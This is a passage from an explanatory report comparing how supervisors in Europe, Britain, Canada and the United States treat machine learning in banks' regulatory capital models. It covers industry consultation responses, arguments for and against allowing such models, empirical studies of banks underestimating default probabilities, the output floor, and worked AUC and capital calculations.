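An amendment of April 2026 extended the same principles to these banks' stress-testing models, according to Vivian Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. The PRA discussed machine learning with 21 firms in October 2025. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants at later roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported in April that the authorities planned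 further refinements during the year.

### Canada: neutral principles with more detail on machine learning

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has published a new version of its guideline on model risk, *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, the older version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*. The new version will cover all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

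The guideline mentions machine learning far more often than SR 26-2 does, and expressly includes it in the definition of a model. Before building a machine learning model, the bank should consider how explainable the model needs to be, whether a "black box" calls for alternative controls, and whether the results could be biased. The level of explainability required can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. Independent reviewers then check that the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use. Once the model is running, the bank needs procedures for drift and for models that reset their own parameters.

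OSFI still regards *Guideline E-23* as a neutral framework. In the accompanying letter, OSFI's Amar Munipalle answered a request for clearer expectations on generative AI by stating that the outcomes and principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". The guideline's passages on machine learning describe how to apply those principles to a harder case.

### The case for neutral rules, and the reply

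Technology-neutral rules direct attention to what a model does. A neural network that looks for typing errors in a loan database can do less harm than a plain regression that sets the capital for a mortgage portfolio, but a rule triggered by the technique alone would direct the inspector to the neural network.

Special rules also need a boundary, and banks have a reason to stay on the lighter side of it. A bank could take a logistic regression and feed it 400 variables, many of them squares and combinations of others. The result might be as hard to read as a small set of decision trees, yet the ECB's definition of machine learning excludes logistic regression. On the German list, the same model would attract attention for its complexity and its data. (The ECB isn't powerless here, since the general conditions in EU law apply to every capital model.)

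Those who wanted specific rules reply that under a neutral rule a bank knows the goal but not what evidence will satisfy the supervisor. A bank that guesses wrong may have to discard a model after years of work. The ECB wrote its section on machine learning in response to requests for clarification. Some respondents in Britain and Canada wanted more help with explainability, even where they did not object to the principles.

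OSFI's answers show that a neutral framework can meet such requests only in part. OSFI added guidance on explainability at each stage of a model's life, but gave less help to firms that asked how a constantly changing model could satisfy a requirement to approve modifications. According to Munipalle, institutions should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. This gives banks freedom but doesn't tell them which criteria OSFI would find too loose.

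### Where the two positions really differ

Much of the difference between this position and the European one is in the wording. The EU's capital law is also technology-neutral, and the ECB's guide only interprets that law. Like the German authorities, the ECB examines more complex or more central models more closely and wants better performance to justify the complexity. The ECB approves the capital models of the largest German banks, so its guide matters more to them than the German paper.

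However, the label "machine learning" has practical consequences at the ECB. For example, the ECB typically expects a yearly in-depth audit of machine learning models that are highly complex or update themselves. Under the German approach, a bank would reach a similar result only by considering the model's individual characteristics.

The ECB and SR 26-2 also differ on who checks a model and when. The ECB wants large and complex banks to keep developers and validators in separate units, and to validate a model before first use. SR 26-2 calls for sufficient independence, puts less weight on the organisation chart and allows some use before validation is complete. They differ partly because the ECB is describing the conditions for a capital permission, while the American agencies are advising on models of every kind. A fair comparison would set the ECB's guide against the American capital rules.

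The German authorities' own proposals show how hard it is to do without the label "machine learning". BaFin and the Bundesbank listed the first use of a machine learning method for a given task among the signs that could help identify a model change. The ECB uses much the same trigger. To apply it, the bank and its supervisor first have to agree on whether the new method is machine learning.

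## The banks' case, and how far they have used machine learning

Banks mostly accept the general rules for capital models, but they complain that they cannot tell in advance whether a supervisor would approve a model built with machine learning, and so have little reason to build one. They made this case to BaFin and the Bundesbank in 2021 and to the EBA in early 2022.

The evidence for the banks' case is thin. The EBA received 14 responses to its consultation, three of them confidential. Its consultation page, *Discussion on machine learning for IRB models* (2021), lists the other 11. Eight came from associations, two from the advisory firms Mazars and Prometeia, and one from a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo of Italy. An association's reply merges the views of members who may disagree, and it rarely gives the number of members that use a technique. The respondents also stood to gain from lighter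 conditions.

### Why banks wait for someone else to go first

AFME's *Response to Discussion Paper Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2022) makes the argument most fully. AFME, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, represents large banks and other firms in wholesale markets. It thought machine learning was unlikely to be feasible for capital models without precedents or clear criteria for acceptance. Its members did not know how much explanation would satisfy EU law. For example, AFME asked whether a bank could use a model that it could explain in figures but not fully in business terms.

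A bank has to pay for specialist staff, computing power and extra controls before it knows whether the supervisor will approve its model. Banks typically rebuild their capital models under multi-year plans that supervisors monitor, and AFME warned that a complex new technique makes those plans harder to deliver. The co-operative banks' association, EACB (2022), said that banks had already invested heavily in adjusting their models after reviews by the EBA and the ECB, and should not have to write off such spending again.

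Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine learning model costs €5 million more to develop than a regression and would be worth €8 million more to the bank if approved. With a 90% chance of approval, the bank expects to gain €2.2 million. With a 50% chance, it expects to lose €1 million. A bank that can't tell which chance is closer to the truth will probably build the regression. Clearer criteria, even strict ones, would help the bank because it could drop a hopeless project before spending the money.

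Some banks were developing machine learning models, or had almost finished them, and were waiting to see whether they could submit them, according to a *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that appears to come from the consultancy Prometeia. Most banks would not risk the investment until they had guidance or at least knew how the first applicants had fared. In most of the cases the consultancy had seen, the bank built the machine learning part as a separate module that it could switch off if the module endangered approval.

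Waiting for other banks to apply first is a poor strategy when supervisors keep their decisions confidential. A bank that wins approval has little reason to tell its competitors what persuaded the supervisor, and its experience may not be a good guide for a bank in another country. WatersTechnology's *EBA to consult on banks’ machine learning use* reported complaints that national supervisors were applying existing rules unevenly.

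Banks worried about delay as well as refusal. AFME wanted supervisors to have enough skilled staff and to say how long they would take to reach an opinion. Some respondents to BaFin and the Bundesbank asked for faster approvals to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

### Reasons that have little to do with supervisors

Some of the industry's replies suggest that uncertainty is only part of the explanation. The German Banking Industry Committee, the joint body of Germany's banking associations, told the EBA that pure machine learning models had brought only a "limited" gain in predictive power, and that many institutions had hesitated for this reason. (The *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* is unsigned, but it shares passages with the committee's reply to the German supervisors.) EACB likewise reported that regression already predicted defaults extremely well. But the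 two replies use almost the same words on this point, so they probably draw on some of the same banks and should not count as independent evidence.

A lack of data also limits the use of machine learning. AFME pointed out that lending to large companies produces few defaults for a model to learn from. Portfolios with many defaults provide more data, but the German committee found that regression performs outstandingly on them. If both are right, the portfolios best suited to training machine learning models are also those where banks have the least need to replace regression.

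Intesa Sanpaolo had a better experience. It tested boosted trees and random forests against logistic regression on consumers and small businesses, and chose boosted trees for their accuracy and stability. It published no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was.

Other respondents gave mixed reasons. The French Banking Federation's *FBF Response to the EBA Discussion Paper on Machine Learning* (2022) cites difficulties with interpretation and implementation, as well as uncertain acceptance. The federation also expected the EU's new capital rules to limit machine learning's advantage over simpler methods. The consultancy's list included the pandemic, a lack of expertise, senior managers' limited awareness and new data sources with too short a history.

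These replies make it plausible that uncertainty stops banks from submitting some models, but they do not show that it matters more than the data, the skills or machine learning's modest gain over regression.

### Complexity and human control

The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC) also disputed that machine learning is inherently complex. In its answers to the questionnaire for BaFin and the Bundesbank's *Maschinelles Lernen in Risikomodellen* (2021), it argued that neither the models nor the data are necessarily more complex than in traditional methods. In the summary of its comments to the EBA, it wrote that the decisive factor is always the application.

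The English summary of the German consultation mistranslates part of this argument. It gives this committee's complaint as being about transparency "that does not appear to be available", but the committee wrote "nicht geboten scheint", which means that the demand does not seem warranted. So the committee was objecting that inspectors ask for too much transparency, not conceding that banks cannot supply it.

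The committee has a point that the label "machine learning" is a poor guide to a model's complexity, as the regression with 400 variables showed. But it also told the EBA that low explanatory power was perhaps the biggest drawback of machine learning in credit risk, and that the logic of such models was much more complicated than that of logistic regression. Its argument is a good reason not to treat every machine learning model as complex, but it does not justify relaxing the checks on a large random forest, the kind of model the EBA was asking about.

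Respondents disagreed more openly about human involvement. AFME complained that supervisors often require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or can correct the model's results in daily use. This limits automation, one of the benefits banks hope for. By contrast, *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, from the savings banks' association ESBG, called for human intervention in every phase, including a person who can act against the model's result.

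AFME gave no estimate of what the requirement costs. The CRR requires human judgement alongside any statistical model, so part of the complaint is about the law and would apply to a regression too. The cost probably varies a great deal between portfolios. Intesa Sanpaolo planned to use machine learning mainly where ratings were already highly automated and overrides less frequent. Its small-business model had an override process, while its consumer model involved no human judgement once in use.

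### Guidance: how much, and how soon

The associations agreed that they wanted certainty, but not on how the EBA should provide it. They also reported different levels of use.

| Respondent | Use in capital models | What it wanted from the EBA |
|---|---|---|
| AFME | Many members had none; a few used components or supporting tools | Clear criteria, with minimum standards separate from recommended practice |
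| French Banking Federation | No sophisticated models; one member was considering a random forest | Principles that take account of how much is at stake |
| ESBG | A number of members, some with gradient boosting | A clear framework with some detail on compliance, without over-regulation |
| EACB | Rare | Caution, and no recommendations too early |
| German Banking Industry Committee | Rare, with some use in PD and LGD work | No principles yet |
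| Intesa Sanpaolo | Boosted trees in one approved model and one awaiting approval | Principles, but no severe rules specific to machine learning |

Those who wanted the EBA to wait feared that early rules would fix expectations before banks had learned what worked. But a bank that won't invest without guidance won't gain that experience with a capital model. To get around this, the German committee suggested first running machine learning models in a "shadow environment", where the bank would compare their results with those of the model in force but not use them to set capital. This would give the bank evidence about performance, though it would still have to pay for the development.

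### Use in capital models

According to the EBA's 2023 follow-up report, most institutions still relied on variants of regression for capital. Where they used machine learning, or intended to, it was mainly to rank borrowers in PD models. Respondents also used random forests and boosted trees to choose risk drivers, the variables that go into a model. The final model can then still be an ordinary regression.

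One respondent linked banks' focus on ranking to the length of their data histories. A bank can develop a ranking on a fairly short period, but it needs long-run averages to attach PDs to the grades. New data sources, which are often the reason for trying machine learning, may not go back far enough. The consultancy had seen no bank use machine learning to attach PDs, but AFME reported that some firms had used it for both steps.

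Only a few respondents mentioned using machine learning to value collateral, mostly property. Supervisors in several countries told the EBA that they thought this use was more common than the replies suggested, and that some projects had reached implementation. Collateral values matter for capital because they affect how much a bank expects to recover after a default. The supervisors' comments suggest that the replies may have understated banks' use of machine learning in general.

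The German consultation had found similarly little use in capital models, even though some respondents considered the methods highly promising there.

### Use in lending and fraud detection

Banks have used machine learning more where they don't need a supervisor's permission for each model. In a 2020 survey by the Institute of International Finance, 68% of firms used machine learning in production and another 26% had pilot projects. Those figures cover all purposes, and the institute's earlier surveys on credit risk also included monitoring and debt collection, so none of these surveys shows how many firms used it in capital models. In its reply to the EBA, the institute didn't answer the detailed questions because it was still collecting data for a new survey.

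*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong increase in AI use from 2023 to 2024, including for credit scoring and fraud detection. It uses the ECB's annual data collection, which covered 107 large banks for 2023 and 110 for 2024. The count is not an exact measure of machine learning in the narrower sense used by the EBA and the ECB's guide because, as the paper notes, it is unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the AI Act.

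In 2025 the ECB and national supervisors also held workshops with 13 banks chosen from those that had reported these uses. The banks mainly used decision-tree models for credit scoring and fraud detection. They used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. They usually developed the models themselves but often ran them on outside cloud services. Most used tools to explain their models, and none let a model keep learning after deployment.

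The banks saw benefits from better performance but had trouble putting a financial value on them. This weakens the industry's case, because a bank that can't measure the gain from a lending model will find it hard to show that the gain justifies complexity in a capital model. A few banks also seemed not to fully understand how some of their models reached their results, and the banks did not share a definition of explainability. Singh and colleagues caution against generalising from such a small sample. All the banks already used AI, so their practices may well be more developed than the sector's.

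The EBA had worried that the use test might discourage banks from using machine learning in lending. The consultancy observed banks adopting it there anyway, without updating their capital models to match. If loan officers rely on a newer score, the bank will find it harder to show that the capital model's rating still plays an essential role, as the use test requires. The test therefore puts some pressure on banks to bring machine learning into their capital models, despite the doubts about approval.

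### Known approvals

In its public reply to the EBA, Intesa Sanpaolo reported that in 2021 "the Regulator", which it did not name, validated machine learning components in the bank's model for rating small businesses that the capital rules treat as retail customers. A similar model for consumers was awaiting a decision in February 2022.

The machine learning components estimate probability of default (PD), and only at the ranking stage. The bank developed the models on 80% of its data and kept 20% for testing. It also used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the part left out. The bank then kept only the most important variables, as long as performance held up. It analysed each variable's contribution with SHAP, an explanation tool based on game theory. The models used no unstructured data and did not update themselves.

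The supervisor accepted a model with these features, but the bank disclosed no conditions attached to the approval, so readers cannot tell which features the supervisor insisted on and which the bank chose itself. The bank asked supervisors to give due weight to better performance and not to demand "additional redundant tests", which may reflect its experience of the process.

AFME also mentioned an unnamed bank whose rating system for companies, approved for capital purposes, included a machine learning component that used text from annual reports. AFME did not describe the supervisor's review or any conditions attached to the approval. In both cases machine learning was only part of the rating system, so neither is a precedent for a model based entirely on machine learning.

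Refusals are harder to trace than approvals because banks have an incentive to mention approvals but not rejections, and they may withdraw an application before the supervisor formally decides. The two known approvals therefore don't show how often applications succeed.

### How far the ECB has answered the complaint

The ECB's 2025 section on machine learning removed banks' most basic uncertainty by confirming that the ECB will consider such models and listing what its teams will examine. By marking some points as best practice, the ECB also partly separated expectations from recommendations, as AFME had asked. Intesa Sanpaolo, which had argued against an approval process specific to machine learning, got less of what it wanted.

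But the section gives no precedents and no threshold for the gain in performance. In the invented example above, a bank could use the section to rule out some hopeless projects, but would still have to guess at a reasonable project's chances.

In March 2026 the ECB announced that it would approve changes to internal models faster if the bank's internal control function credibly confirms that the revised model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to introduce it (ECB, 2026). If the new model lowers risk weights, a floor limits the capital saving until the ECB has examined the model in a targeted on-site inspection. A bank whose switch to machine learning qualified for this procedure could start using the model sooner, but would still have to pay for development before knowing whether it would receive the full saving.

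## The view that capital should not depend on machine learning

The supervisors and banks described so far accept that machine learning could help set capital under the right conditions. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, rejected that idea in *‘Just Say No’ to Machine Learning in IRB Models* in December 2021, a month after the EBA published its discussion paper. She accepts that banks may find machine learning useful for assessing credit risk internally, but wants supervisors to keep it out of the capital calculation altogether.

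### Allen's argument, premise by premise

1. Internal models have already failed once. The 2008 crisis exposed serious flaws in the IRB approach, so supervisors should not make it more complex.
2. Banks have too little relevant data. Allen quotes the mathematician Rama Cont, who said in 2017 that finance is strong in data on consumer loans and credit cards but has "only one market history".
3. Algorithms that learn probabilities tend to neglect rare events, and capital exists to absorb the losses from rare, costly events.
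4. People choose the algorithm and the data, and then label, tune and test. Each step gives a bank a chance to push its capital requirement down.
5. Supervisors may miss this because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a computer produced it. Allen expects the bias to grow with complexity, which would reward banks for choosing the least explainable models.
6. Banks that buy algorithms or data from the same vendors will all underestimate the same risks, which could cause havoc in a crisis.
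7. Explanations do not solve the problem. They help to reconstruct a past decision, for example when someone suspects discrimination in lending. But a supervisor needs to know how the whole model will behave in an uncertain future.

The point about data is strong for loans to large companies, which rarely default, but weaker for consumer loans, as Cont's own remark implies. Still, a bank can't learn much about recessions from a million borrowers who all lived through the same one, though it can learn a lot about borrowers.

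The point about rare events is weaker for regulatory capital because the Basel Committee's formula adds the severe downturn. No IRB model has to predict the crisis itself, whatever technique the bank uses. The more indirect danger is that a ranking learned in calm years may stop working in a bad one, and the formula would then start from the wrong PDs.

Allen gives no evidence that supervisors defer more to complex models. The ECB's guide adds checks as complexity rises, which suggests the opposite, but an inspector could still miss a choice the bank has hidden.

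Allen's proposal also conflicts with the use test. A bank that used machine learning for lending but not for calculating capital might have to move the portfolio to the standardised approach, where the test does not apply.

### The older case for simple rules

Allen built on *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). They noted that a dog catches a frisbee without any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They argued that simple rules can also work better in finance when the past is a poor guide to the future. More parameters increase the risk of overfitting, and their rough guess was that a large bank's loan book alone needed thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, often estimated from 20 to 30 years of data.

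They tested the idea on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of these banks failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the failed banks' risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors. But the failed banks' leverage ratios, which compare capital with total assets and ignore risk weights, averaged 1.2 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference.

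Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggested that risk weights may work better for simple banks, or that the leverage limit already applied to American banks may have pushed some of them into riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect.

They also tried to predict failures among these American banks from five standard indicators of a bank's health. When they fitted the five-indicator model to random samples of 100 banks, it predicted failures among the rest less accurately than assuming the average failure rate. With samples of 1,000 banks, it was more accurate than the average but less accurate than a model that used liquidity alone.

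These experiments support caution about small samples. They are weaker evidence about a consumer-loan model trained on hundreds of thousands of borrowers, and none of them involved machine learning. The speech also supports a broader conclusion than Allen's, that capital should not depend on regressions either. Haldane and Madouros thought that floors under the models' results would help, but that only removing internal models from the rules would make the rules simple.

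### The worry about variable capital requirements

Supervisors want banks with the same loans to hold similar capital, but internal models have often failed to produce that result. Federal Reserve Governor Daniel Tarullo criticised the use of internal models for capital in 2014. Money and Banking's *Bank capital requirements* supported his criticism, and its main objection was that different banks' models give very different requirements for the same portfolio.

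Fraisse and Hurlin (2024), in *Modèles internes des banques pour le calcul du capital réglementaire*, warned that machine learning could work against the aim of the EU's newest capital rules, which is to reduce differences in capital requirements that come from internal models. Fraisse works at the French banking supervisor, the ACPR, and Hurlin at the University of Orléans, but the note gives their own views. The few studies of machine learning's effect on capital found increases in some cases and reductions in others, depending on the portfolio, the tests and the type of model. Requirements could therefore diverge further if every bank made its own choices.

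In their note, Fraisse and Hurlin warned that variability could increase if banks adopted machine learning without precise technical recommendations. They did not recommend a ban, and concluded by favouring inherently interpretable machine learning models. Their concern is a reason to narrow banks' choices, and it applies to any technique that leaves those choices wide.

### How approved models performed in Germany

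Allen's claim that banks will use their freedom to lower capital can be checked against conventional models, which banks have used to calculate regulatory capital since 2007. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied corporate loans in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, the 45 largest and most sophisticated adopted the IRB approach. These banks moved their portfolios to IRB one at a time, as supervisors approved each model.

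This gradual move made it possible to compare different banks' PDs for the same company. A company might borrow from two of these banks in the same year, one with its loan already under the IRB approach and the other with its loan still waiting for IRB approval. Only the first bank's PD affected capital. The two estimates should have been similar, but the PDs that counted for capital were 22% to 29% lower.

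The lower estimates were also wrong. In every year of the study, more of the IRB loans defaulted than the banks had predicted. The gap was widest among the loans the banks rated safest, where a small cut in PD saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. The researchers estimated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital the banks needed for the unsecured part of their IRB loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

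Several results suggest that incentives contributed to the underestimation. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company. Banks also charged more interest on the IRB loans, as if they knew these loans were riskier, although the researchers could estimate interest rates for only a small part of the sample. But PDs did not fall when an existing loan moved to the new approach, and the underestimation was worse in loans granted after the reform. This could have a more innocent explanation, because the bank whose model gives a company the lowest PD may be the one that wins its business. Behn and colleagues accept that this may also have happened, and point out that the bank ends up with too little capital either way.

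In a result that matters particularly for machine learning, the approved models were better than the unapproved ones at separating companies that later defaulted from those that did not, but they still understated the risk. A supervisor who had looked only at how well the models ranked borrowers would have missed this problem.

### Lower estimates at weaker banks in the United States

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the PDs that 15 banks reported between 2010 and 2013 for 14,870 loans that several banks shared. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's PD was from the median PD reported for that loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

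Banks with lower capital ratios tended to report lower PDs. Across whole portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third. The link was stronger for privately held companies, because there is less public information about them to contradict a bank's estimate. The weaker banks' PDs also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks left out relevant information.

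This study measures only disagreement between banks, so it cannot show which bank was right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period and did not have permission to use their estimates for capital. But they were already building the models that would later determine their capital requirements, and the pattern matches the German one.

### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

A case from trading shows how quickly a new model can remove a constraint. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. It used value-at-risk to limit the portfolio's risk. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on one trading day in twenty.

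In January 2012, JP Morgan's Chief Investment Office was over its value-at-risk limit. According to a US Senate subcommittee report excerpted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), the office's analysts concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and the office hurriedly adopted another. The new model immediately halved the portfolio's value-at-risk, which ended the breach and let the traders take on considerably more risk. The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

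The bank later called the episode an "interim change". According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn’t require prior disclosure*, the bank's chief financial officer told the securities regulator that the bank had reversed the change before filing its quarterly report in May.

The case supports Allen's point that a bank under pressure can find technical reasons for a convenient model. It is poor evidence about approval, because JPMorgan should have obtained the OCC's approval for the new model but had not. It is no evidence about machine learning, because the model was conventional.

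### The ECB's review of models already in use

The largest public record of approved models comes from the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, covering models for credit risk, market risk and counterparty risk, which is the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract fails to pay. They found more than 5,800 deficiencies that the banks had to address and rated about 30% of them severe.

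For loans to consumers and small businesses, 67% of the investigations produced at least one severe finding about PD, and 95% produced at least one about LGD. For portfolios with few defaults, such as loans to larger companies and banks, 96% of the investigations produced a severe finding about PD or LGD.

The ECB imposed limits until the repairs were made, for example by requiring more cautious estimates. About three-quarters of its 253 decisions contained at least one such limit. The limits and the model changes approved during the review together raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The banks' ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

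The ECB nevertheless concluded that banks could keep using internal models. It attributed some findings to unclear rules or differing national interpretations, so not all 5,800 findings reflect attempts to save capital. In March 2026 the ECB reported that confidence in the models had grown since the review. It also encouraged banks to return to the standardised approach where a model covers a small portfolio, has little representative data or costs a lot to maintain.

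The review therefore supports both sides. Supervisors had let seriously deficient models set capital, sometimes for years, but they eventually found the deficiencies and made banks hold more capital. The review also found that many PD models for consumers and small businesses were weak at separating good borrowers from bad ones, the task where machine learning is most likely to help.

### The output floor

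The output floor limits how far a model that underestimates risk can lower a bank's capital requirement, even if no supervisor notices the error. Under the Basel Committee's final standard of 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standardised approach and €80 billion with its internal models. Its minimum capital, at 8%, is €6.4 billion. A new machine learning model then reduces the internal figure to €70 billion. Minimum capital would fall to €5.6 billion without the floor, but the floor requires the bank to count €72.5 billion, so the minimum is €5.8 billion. Any further reduction in the bank's PDs would not lower that minimum.

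In the German data, banks held about €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending for the safest quarter of loans, while actual default rates implied €6.10. The standardised approach required €8 for a typical company, so a 72.5% floor on those loans alone would have required €5.80, close to the €6.10 implied by default rates.

But the floor applies to the bank's total and not to each portfolio. A bank whose other models are cautious could still hold far too little against one group of loans without reaching the floor. The floor also leaves the wrong PDs in place, and the bank may go on using them to price loans. (The temporary limit that the ECB places on savings from a newly changed model is a separate safeguard.)

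### Internal credit models in the United States

In the United States, the Collins amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in effect sets the capital floor for banks with internal models at 100% of the standardised requirement, as Haldane and Madouros noted. A machine learning model could raise such a bank's requirement but could not lower it below the standardised figure.

In 2023 the American agencies proposed to end the use of internal models for credit risk capital. They withdrew that plan in March 2026 and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes reported in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026), that the new proposals set no deadline for implementation. Unless a final rule changes the current requirements, the 100% floor gives American banks little reason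 to seek approval for a machine learning credit model in order to save capital.

### Whether these failures count against machine learning

A ban on machine learning would have prevented none of the failures described above, because they involved conventional models. The German and American studies trace much of the problem to banks' incentives, and Behn and colleagues write that their paper is not about "the complexity of models per se". If the problem is that a bank gains by rating its borrowers as safe, it gains just as much when a regression understates their risk. The evidence would then support limiting internal models of every kind, as the output floor does.

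Allen's side can reasonably answer that complexity may make the same incentives more harmful. In Germany, the mismatch between risk weights and losses was greater for banks on the advanced version of the IRB approach, which lets banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. In the American data, the bias was stronger where outsiders had less information. Both results suggest that machine learning would make underestimation worse if it gives banks more choices that supervisors can't see.

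Machine learning may give banks more room to choose a model that lowers their capital requirement, but this is not certain, because the developer of a regression also chooses variables, cut-off points and sample periods. With boosted trees, a bank can automatically train hundreds of versions of a model, find several that are about equally accurate, and submit the one that requires the least capital. An inspector could use the stored seeds and settings to reproduce that version exactly, but would need a record of every version the bank tried to see the ones it discarded. The ECB recommends keeping such a record as best practice but does not require it.

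Only two approvals are publicly known, so too few machine learning models are in use to repeat the German comparison on them. The existing evidence strongly supports distrusting banks' own estimates, but offers much less support for singling out machine learning.

Supervisors can also address Allen's concern about scarce data without banning a technique. The Basel Committee's final standards no longer let banks use their own LGD estimates for some portfolios with few defaults. This restriction applies to both regressions and neural networks, and it leaves banks free to try machine learning on consumer loans, where they have the most data.

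## The trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and its effect on capital

A bank with plenty of data still has to show why a regression is inadequate. The ECB wants a gain in performance to justify the added complexity, and it also accepts better or more efficient business decisions as a reason. Validators should challenge the bank's reasons. The bank has to justify a long list of inputs more strongly than a short one, and the ECB wants business experts to comment on whether the inputs make economic sense.

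The EBA recommends that banks avoid complex modelling choices when a simpler approach gives similar results. It wants banks to "find an appropriate balance between model performance and explainability of the results", as quoted in The Corner's *Using Machine Learning To Calculate Regulatory Capital*.

Both authorities assume that a bank may have to give up some explainability to gain accuracy. How much accuracy it gains depends on the data, the simple model used for comparison and the measure of accuracy.

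### Measuring how well a model ranks borrowers

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of defaulters a model correctly flags and the share of non-defaulters it wrongly flags. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

Suppose a model rated five borrowers a year ago:

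| Borrower | PD from the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | No default |
| B | 0.5% | No default |
| C | 1% | Default |
| D | 2% | No default |
| E | 6% | Default |

Pairing each of the two defaulters, C and E, with each of the three other borrowers gives six pairs. The model correctly rated E as riskier than A, B and D, and C as riskier than A and B, but it wrongly rated C as safer than D. It got five of the six pairs right, so its AUC is 0.83, which researchers often write as 83. Random guessing scores 50 on average and a perfect ranking scores 100.

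AUC depends only on how the model ranks the borrowers by risk. If the bank halved all five PDs, the AUC would still be 83, but the bank would hold much less capital. This is how the approved German models could rank companies better than the unapproved ones and still understate the risk. A bank therefore also has to check calibration, which means comparing the PDs with the default rates that follow.

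### Why a sharper ranking lowers capital

In the earlier example, re-rating two loans from a PD of 1% to 0.5% and 1.5% cut the capital they required by about 5%. A wider gap between the borrowers' PDs reduces capital by far more. The table uses the same formula, loan size, LGD and maturity.

| PD | Stressed PD | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 29.7% | €23,700 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 92.3% | €73,900 |
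| 1.9% | 18.6% | 113.2% | €90,600 |

A pair of loans that each have a PD of 1% requires about €147,700 of capital. A pair with PDs of 0.1% and 1.9% requires €114,300, which is 23% less, even though both pairs have an average PD of 1% and an expected loss of €9,000.

Lowering one loan's probability of default (PD) from 1% to 0.1% cuts its risk weight by 63 percentage points, while raising the other's from 1% to 1.9% adds only 21, because the risk-weight curve flattens as PD rises.

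If both borrowers really have a PD of 1%, the bank holds about €33,400 too little capital. The capital calculation is the same whether or not the borrowers' risk really differs, so a lower requirement alone does not prove that the new model measures risk better or that the bank is gaming the rules.

A bank can use later defaults to tell the two cases apart if it has enough loans. Among 1,000 loans, about one should default within a year if the true PD is 0.1%, and about ten if it is 1%. But with only 100 loans, even a true PD of 1% leaves a 37% chance that none will default in that time. A bank that lends to a few hundred large companies could therefore need years of its own data to detect the mistake.

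### Rebuilt models for six French banks

Two studies published in 2021 calculated the capital figures that resulted from using machine learning models. They predate the strongest current techniques, but in 2024 Fraisse and Hurlin still found few studies of this kind.

Fraisse and Laporte (2021), in *Return on Investment on AI*, rebuilt capital models for the six largest banking groups lending to companies in France. They read supervisors' confidential validation reports to see how the real models worked, then imitated those models with a logistic regression for each bank, using financial ratios that Banque de France analysts had selected. They trained four other kinds of model on the same companies: a penalised regression (which shrinks the weights to limit overfitting), random forests, boosted trees and three neural networks. The largest network had 14 units in three layers, which is tiny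 by current standards.

The data covered 229,657 companies. The researchers trained the models on data from 2009 to 2014 and tested them on data from 2015. They used the same procedure to form grades and assign PDs for every technique, including statistical tests from the ECB's inspection guide, so only the ranking method differed. The results below are averages across the six banks, and the capital column uses the most conservative PDs.

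| Model | AUC, training years | AUC, 2015 | Neighbouring grades clearly different, 2015 | Change in risk-weighted assets per €100 lent, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (reference) | 83 | 83 | 85% of tests | – |
| Penalised regression | 84 | 85 | 78% | €0 |
| Neural network, one layer | 85 | 85 | 78% | +€2 |
| Neural network, two layers | 86 | 85 | 81% | −€2 |
| Neural network, three layers | 87 | 86 | 82% | €0 |
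| Boosted trees | 88 | 86 | 72% | +€18 |
| Random forest | 97 | 87 | 67% | −€5 |

The gains in accuracy were small. In 2015 the random forest scored four points higher than the reference regression, but the penalised regression, which is not machine learning by the supervisors' definition, scored two points higher. The reference regression had the lowest AUC but produced the most clearly separated grades in the test year.

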